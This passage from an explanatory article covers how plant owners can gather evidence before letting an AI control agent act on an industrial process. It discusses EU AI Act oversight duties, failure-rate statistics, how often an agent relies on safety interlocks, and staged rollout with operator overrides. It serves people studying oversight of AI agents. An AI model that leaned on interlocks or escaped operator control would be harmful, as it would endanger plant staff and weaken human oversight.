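| AI Act, Article 14 | the people overseeing a high-risk system | the means to understand its limits, resist over-reliance, override it and stop it safely |

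None of these provisions specifies the handover report that an operator needs. A plant could keep perfect logs and its operators might still not know why the agent had stopped. The agencies also call it an open question whether today's explanation tools are adequate for industrial plants, so an owner can't assume that buying one will be enough.

### Evidence for letting an agent act

Savings are the easiest benefit to demonstrate. A plant can alternate between the agent and its previous control method for several months, so that both run in similar weather and at similar loads. Safety takes much longer to demonstrate because serious failures are rare.

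If failures happen at random at a rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λT is about 3. A trial without failures therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/T. The 35 days at Yokkaichi couldn't rule out an average of one failure every 12 days. A year without failures would still be consistent with an average of up to three a year.

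Interlocks reduce the danger but don't remove the need for this evidence. For example, the drum's trip reduces overfilling from once in 10 years to once in 1,000. If an agent made the drum need its trip once a year, the drum would overfill once in 100 years, even with the trip unchanged. Owners therefore need to know how often an agent relies on the interlocks, as well as whether they are intact. To show that an agent relies on them no more than once in 10 years, a company would need about 30 years on one column, or one year on 30 similar columns, in which the agent never relied on them.

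Smaller events provide evidence sooner. An agent may come close to a trip, reach one of its limits or hand back control many times before it causes an accident. Companies could collect these events in stages:

- **The agent runs without any effect on the plant.** Engineers compare its choices with what operators did, especially during upsets.
- **Operators enter its proposals by hand.** Engineers record every refusal and check later who was right. If operators never refuse anything, even deliberately bad proposals in simulator training, their approval adds little protection.
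- **The agent acts within narrow limits.** Engineers count trips, near-trips, interventions and handovers, and record how much time each handover left.
- **The operator becomes the fallback.** Before this step, operators who have spent months without manual control practise taking over on a simulator, at short notice and with the real handover report.

Yokogawa's staged introduction included the checks against live data and the proposals entered by hand. Its announcements don't include how often operators refused a proposal or stopped the agent after it went live. Those counts would be easy to publish, and other plants could learn more from them about the risk of letting agents act than from another figure for steam savings.
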